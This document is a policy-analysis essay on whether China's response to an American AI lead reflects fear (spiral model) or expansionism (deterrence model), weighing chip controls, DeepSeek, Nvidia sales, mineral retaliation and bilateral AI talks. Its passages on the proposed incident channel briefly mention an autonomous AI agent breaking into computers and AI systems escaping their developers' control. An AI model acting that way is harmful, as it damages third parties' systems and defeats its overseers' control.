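| Question | Frightened rival (spiral model) | Expansionist rival (deterrence model) | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does its effort rise? | After the leader's threatening moves | On its own schedule, or when the leader looks weak | Companies replacing imports that the leader has cut off |
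| What does it build? | Backup systems and nuclear forces that could survive an attack | Means of coercing or invading others | Weapons that serve both purposes |
| What does it do after a concession? | Relaxes, perhaps slowly | Demands more | Suspicion of a trick, or demands made for a domestic audience |
| How does it behave as the gap narrows? | More calmly | More boldly | Other changes in the military balance |
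| Does it offer cooperation that would cost an expansionist state something? | Yes, even after catching up | No, or only while it is behind | Unwillingness to pay, or to accept second place |
| What do its leaders discuss in private? | Dangers | Opportunities | Leaders who believe their own excuses |
| Do the leader's allies hedge too? | Some do, because the lead could threaten anyone | No, because only aggressors have cause to worry | Industrial policy, or fear that the leader will abandon them |

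### When effort rises, and what it buys

Judging the timing requires dated records, such as budgets, equipment orders, construction starts at chip factories, and the government's published plans. If Chinese spending stayed on a path set years earlier through several rounds of American restrictions, that would be evidence against the spiral model. A jump in spending after each display of American strength would be weaker evidence against the belief that strength discourages a rival, because an expansionist state may also hurry when it sees its chances shrinking.

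Commercial motives are the biggest problem in telling the two models apart. If the United States stops selling chips to China, Chinese companies need other chips and Chinese chipmakers gain customers, so investment rises even if nobody in Beijing is frightened. Spending that no company would choose for profit, such as burying a data centre or keeping a second one idle in case of attack, is better evidence.

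A rival may also copy the leader for prestige. In *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, Logan and Saunders (2023) expect China to match or outpace American technological advances partly to show that it is a great power. A state with that motive would react promptly to American moves without being afraid of them.

Their study shows how an analyst can test motives against evidence, and how far the method goes. Logan and Saunders set out six explanations of China's nuclear build-up, worked out what forces and other signs each would lead one to expect, and compared these with Chinese sources and public data. They found strong evidence for three explanations:

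- China wants to be sure that it could retaliate after an American attack;
- it wants a nuclear "shield" that would deter the United States from intervening in a war, particularly over Taiwan;
- it wants the status of a great power.

The evidence for bargaining among Chinese officials and armed services was weak, and the evidence for battlefield nuclear weapons or nuclear superiority was weaker still. The finding on superiority is useful because a drive for it would have been the most alarming result. But survivable nuclear forces are less clearly defensive than they first appear. Both a frightened state and an expansionist one would start by building missiles that can survive an attack, the first to be sure it could retaliate and the second to shield itself while it used force.

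They are also a poor measure of the response to AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, China has tried for decades to build a nuclear force that could survive a first strike, so this aim predates worries about an AI lead. Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* adds that the visible changes do not clearly show what arsenal China ultimately wants, or why. Evidence of a reaction to AI would have to be more specific, such as Chinese commanders buying many more decoys to confuse AI-assisted sensors, or taking nuclear communications off networks that AI could penetrate.

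Offensive weapons are ambiguous evidence of a state's motives too. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser gives four reasons why a state that wants only security might buy them. Attack may be much easier than defence, the state may have distant allies to protect, it may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or the threat of a counterattack may help to deter an attack.

Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that Chinese officials see unification with Taiwan as a question of their own country's territory and security, while the United States rejects the use of force to bring it about. The two governments disagree about what the status quo is, so even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan look threatening to Beijing. Chinese landing ships for an invasion of the island are therefore weak evidence about China's aims elsewhere. Stronger evidence against the spiral model would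 be China neglecting its own protection while building the means to coerce distant countries. If China strengthened its data centres and nuclear forces but acquired little that it could use to coerce anyone, that would be strong evidence against the deterrence model.

### What a rival does after a concession

A leading state can choose when to make a concession, which brings this test closer to an experiment than the others. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, models a declining state that withdraws from a region where it has been holding a rising state in check. The withdrawal tempts a hostile rising state to change the regional order, so if the rising state keeps cooperating, its cooperation is better evidence of good intentions than it was before. Yoder finds that a withdrawal yields the most information when the declining state withdraws early, while it is still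 strong.

This suggests that the United States would learn more by relaxing a restriction while it is ahead than by waiting until China has caught up. It should choose a restriction it could restore. For example, renting Chinese companies computing power in American data centres would be easier to reverse than selling them chips.

China's acceptance of the computing power would not help tell the models apart, because any state would use it. China's next move in the same dispute would be more useful evidence, such as easing a restriction of its own or adding a demand. A frightened rival might do neither at first. Jervis expects states in a security dilemma to suspect that friendly gestures are meant to make them lower their guard, so one concession met with silence is weak evidence for either model. A government might also make loud demands to please nationalists at home while quietly easing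 its policy.

If a state made several substantial concessions and its rival followed each with demands that went beyond the original grievance, that would count strongly against the spiral model. It would count against the deterrence model if the rival had the chance to demand more but eased its own policy instead. Governments occasionally get more direct evidence. Jervis mentions that in 1946 the former Soviet foreign minister Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would lead only to further demands.

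A state that is both greedy and insecure would arm after a threat, as the spiral model predicts, and demand more after a concession, as the deterrence model predicts. Glaser thinks this likely describes both China and Russia. Seeing both responses would be fairly good evidence of mixed motives, though an analyst who expected only one model to fit might mistake them for noise.

### What a rival does as the gap narrows

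If fear of American superiority makes China hostile, China should become easier to deal with as it catches up. If American superiority restrains China, catching up should make it bolder. Researchers could test this by comparing military incidents, trade retaliation and new demands before and after Chinese developers reached some widely recognised capability.

To tell the models apart, an analyst would need to see how the rival's behaviour changes as the gap does. Boldness at any one moment doesn't show that a state is expansionist, because insecure states, Glaser notes, are less willing to compromise and tend to use more confrontational tactics in crises. Greater aggression as the gap closed would count against the spiral model, and greater moderation would count against the deterrence model, unless something else had changed at the same time. For example, China might be acquiring more ships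 and missiles as its AI improved, and an analyst could easily mistake an effect of the ships for an effect of the AI.

The two responses can also occur together. According to Jervis, Stalin's successors became more hopeful about peace as their nuclear arsenal grew, but still would not pass up chances to expand outside Europe. The narrower gap seems to have reduced their fear without removing their ambition.

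### Offers to cooperate

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why cooperation from a weaker state can mislead. A state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims, because provoking a powerful opponent too soon could end its rise. In the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the American-led order, but observers in Washington could not tell whether it was satisfied with that order or waiting until it was stronger. Similarly, if China is behind in AI and expects to catch up, its cooperation is weak evidence of its aims. Cooperation after it had caught up would be much stronger evidence.

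The terms of an offer also matter. Yoder argues that an arms agreement reveals good intentions only if it favours the other side, because a hostile state would also sign one that improved its relative position. If China proposed that both countries freeze their AI at present levels, it would be accepting second place, which an expansionist government would dislike. But a proposal that only American companies slow down would suit a Chinese government whether or not it was expansionist.

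A frightened state may find it too dangerous to make the offers that would reveal most about its intentions. Logan and Saunders expect China to resist nuclear arms control that would make its forces less survivable or leave it formally inferior to the United States and Russia. A state's refusal to accept a freeze on AI would therefore not prove that it was ambitious. A friendly state may also refuse to contribute to a shared goal because another state is already supporting it. Yoder's example is late nineteenth-century Britain, which could not tell whether the protectionist United States would support open trade once it became strong. Similarly, China might leave expensive safety research to American companies even if it wanted the same safeguards.

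Cooperation on one issue can also mislead observers about a state's aims on others. Chinese leaders who feared losing control of AI might accept strict safety rules while still hoping to dominate their region. An agreement on AI safety would therefore be good evidence about their attitude to AI but much weaker evidence about their other aims.

China's behavior after it catches up with the United States in AI would help tell the two models apart. If China then abandoned limits it had accepted while behind, without any new American provocation, that would count against the spiral model. If it kept to limits that stopped it from exploiting its new strength, that would count against the deterrence model.

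Chinese analysts face a similar problem in judging American intentions. If the American lead in AI is growing, the United States is the rising state in AI, and its restraint today is weak evidence of how it would behave with a commanding lead.

### Private documents and nervous allies

Private records should help more than public behaviour, which is why Jervis turned to the archives to judge which model fit the Cold War. Nobody outside the Chinese government has its private records on AI, so analysts depend on published military writings, speeches and leaks.

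*PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, describes recent Chinese arguments that missile defence, precise conventional weapons, and cyber and space capabilities could undermine a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A writer worried about American technology would make this argument, and so would one interested in what China could do with the same technology. Such writings can help an analyst separate fear from opportunity only if the analyst finds out whose nuclear forces the writers had in mind and what they wanted China to do.

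Even secret documents can be ambiguous. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that "short-sighted policies" had driven Turkey and Iran towards the United States and Britain. Jervis thinks he was almost certainly right that the policies had backfired, but Khrushchev did not say whether the Soviet Union should have wanted less or pursued the same aims more tactfully. Glaser adds that a greedy state may justify its actions by claiming to be insecure, and come to believe the claim. Frightened language in a private Chinese document would therefore be evidence for the spiral model, but not proof. Documents showing that Chinese leaders felt safe and were planning to exploit American weakness would count strongly against the spiral model. The deterrence model assumes that the rival is not afraid, so documents showing that Chinese leaders expected to be attacked or subjugated would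 count against it.

American records matter too, because they would show whether officials foresaw a spiral (a tragedy, in Van Evera's terms) or were surprised by it (a blunder).

Allies' reactions offer another check. Some historians have argued that American leaders invented the Soviet threat or used it as an excuse for expansion. Jervis replies that Canadian and West European leaders should then have found Soviet behaviour less alarming than Americans claimed to, and they do not appear to have done so. Similar reasoning applies to fear of an American AI lead. Countries such as Canada and Japan are not planning to attack the United States. If they built their own models and data centres because they feared what Washington might do with its power over them, it would be hard to maintain that only aggressors mind American strength.

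Budgets and contracts would show how much the allies were spending, but not why. The allies might want jobs and exports, or they might fear that the United States would abandon them rather than dominate them. A better test is whether they would keep paying for their own systems after receiving a reliable guarantee of access to cheaper American ones. If the allies were calm, that would count against the claim that a lead alarms everybody, but China could still be alarmed, since it has less reason to trust the United States.

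### The observer's own bias

The people who interpret this evidence have biases too. Abbe (2026) finds that American observers who try to take China's perspective tend to be egocentric, while Chinese observers tend to see the other side as an adversary. An American analyst may thus assume that Chinese leaders want from AI what Americans would want in their place. A Chinese analyst may assume that an American policy made for commercial or domestic reasons was aimed at China.

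Observers also tend to overlook what a rival could have done but didn't. Jervis notes that both scholars and governments find such restraint hard to count. Some people also have an interest in the answer. According to a history that Glaser cites, American supporters of multiple-warhead missiles exaggerated Soviet progress with the same technology to strengthen their case.

Analysts can easily write down what each model predicts, and what result would change their minds, before the evidence arrives. Without this precaution, they can fit almost any event to the model they already believe. Someone convinced that China is expansionist can call its concessions a trick, while someone convinced that it is frightened can call each new demand defensive.

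### If the problem is future power

In the commitment problem, a rival fears what the leading state could do later. If that fear drives China, its effort would rise after news about future American power, such as evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research, even if American policy towards China had not changed. A friendlier president, or a concession that the next president could withdraw, would make little difference. China would respond more to arrangements that limited the change in power itself. In private documents, Chinese officials might describe current American leaders as reasonable and still recommend urgent action.

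The danger should also be greatest before the United States gains a commanding lead, because China would have more to lose by waiting. After that, China would have less chance of changing the outcome, and so less reason to attack. In the spiral model, by contrast, the lead should keep causing fear and hostility after it is established. If a new president or a few reassuring gestures calmed China, the commitment problem was probably not the main cause.

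An analyst could mistake moderate counter-arming for preparation for war when it is a substitute for war. In Yoder's model in *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), a declining state can hedge through limited containment short of war, which reduces the rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals. Yoder disputes the view that doubts about a rising state's future intentions often make preventive war unavoidable, even between states with compatible goals. If the United States is the rising state in AI, Chinese efforts to limit its advantage might be hedging of this kind.

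### How sure does a government have to be?

A government rarely has time to wait until it knows what its rival wants. How sure it has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose it must choose between firmness and restraint, and faces the following losses, which are invented:

| | Expansionist rival | Frightened rival |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 10 | 40 |
| Restraint | 60 | 5 |

If q is the probability that the rival is expansionist, firmness has the lower expected loss when

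10q + 40(1 − q) < 60q + 5(1 − q)

This simplifies to q > 35/85, or about 0.41. With these losses, a government should be firm even if it thinks the rival is somewhat more likely to be frightened than expansionist. But it should not assume the worst by treating q as 1. Glaser objects to worst-case assumptions because they can lead to policies that are too competitive and provocative.

The threshold moves a long way when one loss changes. If the loss from restraint towards an expansionist rival were 200 instead of 60, perhaps because the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the threshold would fall to 0.16. If instead the loss from firmness towards a frightened rival were 100 rather than 40, perhaps because the rival might attack, it would rise to 0.66. Two officials who agree about China's intentions can therefore disagree about policy. With both changes, the threshold would be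 0.33, not far from the original 0.41. Believing that AI raises the stakes is not by itself a reason for firmness, because higher stakes can make both mistakes worse.

When a rival has mixed motives, firmness and restraint might both have serious drawbacks, and a better estimate of those motives might not make either much more attractive. Glaser thinks the United States is in roughly this position over Taiwan, where he sees only bad options.

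The losses also determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose q starts at 0.50, and a result pointing towards fear is only a third more likely from a frightened rival than from an expansionist one. One such result lowers q to 0.43, which still favours firmness under the original losses. A second lowers it to 0.36, and restraint becomes the better choice. With the threshold at 0.16, it would take six such results to favour restraint. This assumes the results are independent, but several of the tests are affected by Taiwan or rely on the same Chinese publications, so six results that agree may be worth only two or three independent ones.

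The same numbers can be used to judge whether a concession is worth making as a test. With q at 0.50 and the original losses, firmness has an expected loss of 25 and restraint 32.5, so a government with no further evidence should be firm. Suppose the rival's response to a small concession would identify its type correctly 80 percent of the time, whichever type it was. The government could then be firm if the rival demanded more and show restraint if it relaxed, which would reduce the expected loss to 16. The concession would be worth making if the loss from making it were less than 9. If the response identified the rival's type correctly only 60 percent of the time, the expected loss would be 24.5, just 0.5 lower than without the test.

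## What does the record between the United States and China show so far?

Since 2022 the United States has tightened its restrictions on China's AI industry several times and loosened them twice. Each change is a chance to compare what Beijing did next with what the two models predict. None of these episodes is a clean test, because the trade war, Taiwan and the ordinary interests of Chinese companies also influenced Beijing's actions.

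### Chip controls and China's spending

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, including advanced chips. Previously it had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. On 7 October the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the best AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence.

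Beijing did little at first to punish the United States. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December, and the following August it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. But chipmakers in China invested much more. According to the industry association SEMI, they spent about $28 billion on manufacturing equipment in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, while spending in the rest of the world fell.

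The spiral model predicts a jump of this kind after a threatening move, but China had wanted its own chips for years before the controls. Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, aimed to make 70 percent of core components and materials domestically within ten years. The state's main chip investment fund is older still, and comparing its three rounds gives a rough idea of what the controls added.

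| Round | Year | Capital (billion yuan) | American restrictions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 | Few |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | Measures against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | The controls of October 2022 and a tightening a year later |

The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan. The actual figure was about 15 percent higher, so on this measure the controls added fairly little to what the state would have spent anyway. But the second round came after Washington had cut ZTE and Huawei off from American suppliers. If that caused part of the increase, the earlier trend already includes some of the Chinese reaction. Three rounds of one fund are also limited evidence.

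Commercial motives account for some of the equipment boom. Before the controls, Chinese technology companies mostly bought foreign chips, which were better, and factories in China made only about a sixth of the chips the country used. The controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers that years of government plans had failed to attract. Chipmakers also bought equipment early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales, as both did in 2023.

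The controls most likely sped up a programme that already existed. This counts against the hope that an American lead would discourage China from competing, but it is weaker evidence about China's motives, since an ambitious state would hurry as well as a fearful one. Planning documents from before October 2022 would show how much extra China spent because of the controls, but not whether officials spent it out of fear.

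The controls have also limited how much computing power China can buy or build, so they may have slowed China without changing what it wanted. Someone can support them for that reason even if the deterrence model is wrong.

### DeepSeek and a narrower gap

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.6 million. That figure left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the American export limits of October 2022. The United States banned their sale to China a year later.

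A narrower gap should calm a rival that the lead had frightened and embolden one that the lead had restrained. China's AI policy in the following months did not clearly show either effect. In February Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In April he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should face up to the gap in AI and redouble its efforts to become self-reliant. He also called the risks of AI unprecedented. In July Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

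China was much bolder in trade. In April it answered new American tariffs with export controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, missiles and other products. DeepSeek probably had little to do with the change, because China's strength in that dispute came from mines and refineries it had been building up for decades.

Chinese leaders may not have thought the gap had closed, either. Liang had said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. Xi was still talking about a gap three months after R1's release. If the leadership saw DeepSeek as proof of what Chinese engineers could do with too few chips, it had reason to be proud of the company and still feel vulnerable. Only internal assessments from early 2025 would show whether R1 reduced anyone's fear.

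The American reaction is easier to interpret. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call, and in April his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that it had designed for the Chinese market after the H800 ban. Officials had been considering this before R1, so DeepSeek was not the only cause, but China's progress helped persuade the United States that it needed to be firmer even though it was ahead. In the spiral model, either country can react this way, but writers who ask only how China reacts to American strength tend to leave out the American reaction.

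### The chips that China hesitated to buy

The ban on the H20 lasted three months, until the administration told Nvidia in July 2025 that it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

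Simply accepting the chips would have revealed little about China's motives, but Beijing was wary of them. At the end of July 2025, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. According to press reports, Beijing held up the H200 at customs in January 2026 before letting some of the largest Chinese technology companies order it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and said that China was trying to build its own "chip stack".

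This fits the fear of future American power better than it fits either of the original models. The United States had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months, so a Chinese company that relied on American chips could not know whether it could buy the next one. A friendly president could do little to change that. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump also told Fox News the United States might sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they would get good chips only if China stayed behind.

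But wanting to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition would have led the government to much the same policy, even if it had not feared any rival.

The low orders may also exaggerate China's reluctance. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use better American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Washington has now moved to stop this. If orders for the H200 stay low after companies can no longer rent, that will be much stronger evidence that Beijing is willing to give up computing power for independence. If orders rise sharply, they may have been low earlier mostly because companies could rent better chips.

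The deterrence model predicts that concessions will bring further demands. In August 2025, weeks after the H20 decision, the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips. The demand was new but concerned the same grievance, so it is weak evidence that China's aims had grown.

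### Retaliation over minerals

China's export controls on minerals are better evidence for the deterrence model. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration expanded its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In 2022 it had responded to a more important American measure with a legal complaint. Beijing had evidently become more confident that it could hurt the United States.

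Events in 2025 supported that confidence. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing's controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war. Beijing broadened its controls on rare earths in October 2025. This fits the deterrence model, in which a retreat invites more pressure.

Ten days before Beijing announced its new controls on rare earths, the Commerce Department had extended its restrictions to any company in which a restricted firm held at least half the shares, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Beijing saw its controls as a reply to that rule. At the end of October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and both governments suspended their latest measures for a year. An observer who starts with the American retreat in the summer will therefore find support for the deterrence model, while one who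 starts with the new American rule in September will find support for the spiral model.

A clearer case came on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Existing data centres have 90 days from when the rule took effect to obtain licences. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* notes that some commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

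The next day the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027.

American firmness did not provoke immediate retaliation, but probably for reasons that had little to do with American AI. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule, and Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027. Retaliation would also have endangered a trade truce that runs until 10 January. This is deterrence in the general sense, since Beijing had something to lose, but the punishment it risked was tariffs.

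Beijing also gave up very little. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to American military users. The extension lasts only two months, so Beijing can use the same threat again in January.

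The spiral model depends on a rival treating firmness as evidence of hostile intent, so it matters how Chinese officials explained the rule to themselves. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong attributes the rule partly to domestic political pressure and struggles between American departments. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, likewise thinks officials in Beijing see divisions within the administration behind the latest measures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, she says that this gives them a reason to stay close to Trump and "stop this spiral of additional export controls". If officials do see the rule this way, Beijing learned less about American intentions from it than its angry public statements imply, and it can wait for the friendlier faction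 to win.

### The restricted models of 2026

The chip controls changed what China could buy. In 2026, American companies also began to withhold some of their most powerful models from the public. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the model that Amodei cited as evidence of AI's strategic importance. This restriction should make the model slower to copy, because Chinese developers cannot train on its outputs if they cannot use it. It also means that Chinese officials have to judge an important American capability mostly from what Anthropic and its partners say about it.

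China might have hardened its networks and sped up its own programme if it was frightened, or become more accommodating if American strength restrained it. In public, at least, Beijing was fairly accommodating in the months that followed. It kept to the trade truce, received Trump in May and agreed to discuss AI in September. That month it also agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

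Crediting Mythos with these steps would go too far. The truce dates from 2025, before the model existed, and the incident channel has more to do with AI systems that nobody meant to use as weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. The attack on Hugging Face in July had shown that this could happen by accident. If that is what worried Beijing, it was more afraid of losing control of AI, or of Americans losing control of it, than of the size of the American lead.

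Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would show whether China fears Mythos or is indifferent to it. If China had taken parts of its nuclear communications offline, or ordered its banks and power companies to prepare for attacks by AI, outsiders might not learn of it for years. An ordinary programme to improve cyber defences would not be enough to show fear, since China would want one anyway.

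### Refusing to slow down, and agreeing to talk

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, by no more than the American lead allowed, and for tighter controls on chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied in a single sentence that Beijing saw no reason to pause and would continue "open, inclusive development" of AI for the good of all, according to *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

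Chinese state media were more hostile. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who argue that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down want to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony, because they are anxious that China is catching up. The experts had some evidence for this. Amodei wanted to protect the American lead, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China.

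This is weak evidence of a security dilemma, although it resembles the suspicion Jervis expects in one, where each side takes the other's friendly gestures for tricks. The proposal would have left China behind and cut off more of its chip supply, so a security seeker and an expansionist state would both have refused it. A better test would be an American offer to slow down that also reduced the American lead, but nobody in the US government has made one.

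China continued to refuse after that first exchange. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article relaying a South China Morning Post report, gives Gao Wen's response to a second round of appeals from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Gao directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong in December. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that the pace should depend on evidence and markets rather than on powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

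The two men therefore objected to slowing down but were open to some safety rules. The two governments had already begun to talk. On 24 September the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later Beijing confirmed that another round would follow in November, along with the incident channel. Washington, however, described the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Bessent suggested that it might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

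Either government can agree to talk without giving up much, so agreeing is weak evidence about its aims. Running an incident channel would require more from both. Triolo notes that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A government that used the channel honestly would sometimes have to admit that a system had escaped its developers' control, and might have to reveal what the system could do. Both an expansionist China hoping for a secret advantage and an American government determined to protect its lead would be reluctant to disclose these things.

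By early December there was little sign that the channel had got that far. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). But The Free Press Journal's December report describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It adds that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two sides, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject when the presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

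The Shenzhen meeting did produce one apparent agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The only source for it is a television interview with Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but an unwritten promise that nobody can check is a poor signal of either side's intentions.

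Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. On that view, a larger American lead might make China more willing to cooperate. The record cannot be used to test this, because the American lead has never been commanding. But China was willing to talk when the gap was roughly half a year, so talks did not have to wait until one side had won.

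### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Much of the American case for a commanding lead assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Rendall and colleagues draw on a 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu and others about the role of technology companies and their leaders in US–China competition over AI. If he is right, the United States may be reacting mainly to American claims about China rather than to a real Chinese effort to build superintelligence first.

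Chinese policy gives him considerable support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about using AI, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Reaching a threshold first is a much more common theme in American policy documents and company plans. The best evidence for his view may be that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying H20 and H200 chips. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would let its companies buy the best chips on offer and worry about dependence later.

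Still, "almost entirely" is hard to defend if the story is that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017, well before most American politicians had begun to talk about a race, a Chinese government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than the state's plans suggest. DeepSeek says its purpose is to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the eventual goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

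Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for several things. China is competing to have excellent AI, and its government has said so for years. Some of its companies are trying to build AGI or something beyond it. The disputed claim is that the Chinese state has organised the country to reach superintelligence before the United States does, and the public evidence for it is weak. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument against this claim is persuasive. But his point about who says there is a race is only indirect evidence of what China is doing, because a government with a secret programme would also have good reason not to talk about one.

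China's shortage of chips makes its intentions even harder to judge. It has about a sixteenth of America's computing power, so it might behave much the same for several years whether it desperately wanted superintelligence or was content to follow. Either way, it would build chip factories, copy American models and look for more efficient ways to train its own. The difference would show in how it used its first large supply of good Chinese chips, which does not yet exist. If China were racing, it would concentrate those chips in one or two enormous training projects, even if that left fewer for factories and hospitals that wanted to use AI.

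The beliefs of a few people at the top may matter more than any of this, and they have revealed little. At the September summit Trump insisted on calling AI "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. The Chinese Foreign Ministry would neither confirm nor deny Trump's claim, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing kept calling the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Xi may think superintelligence is an American fantasy, or he may think it is close and prefer not to say so.
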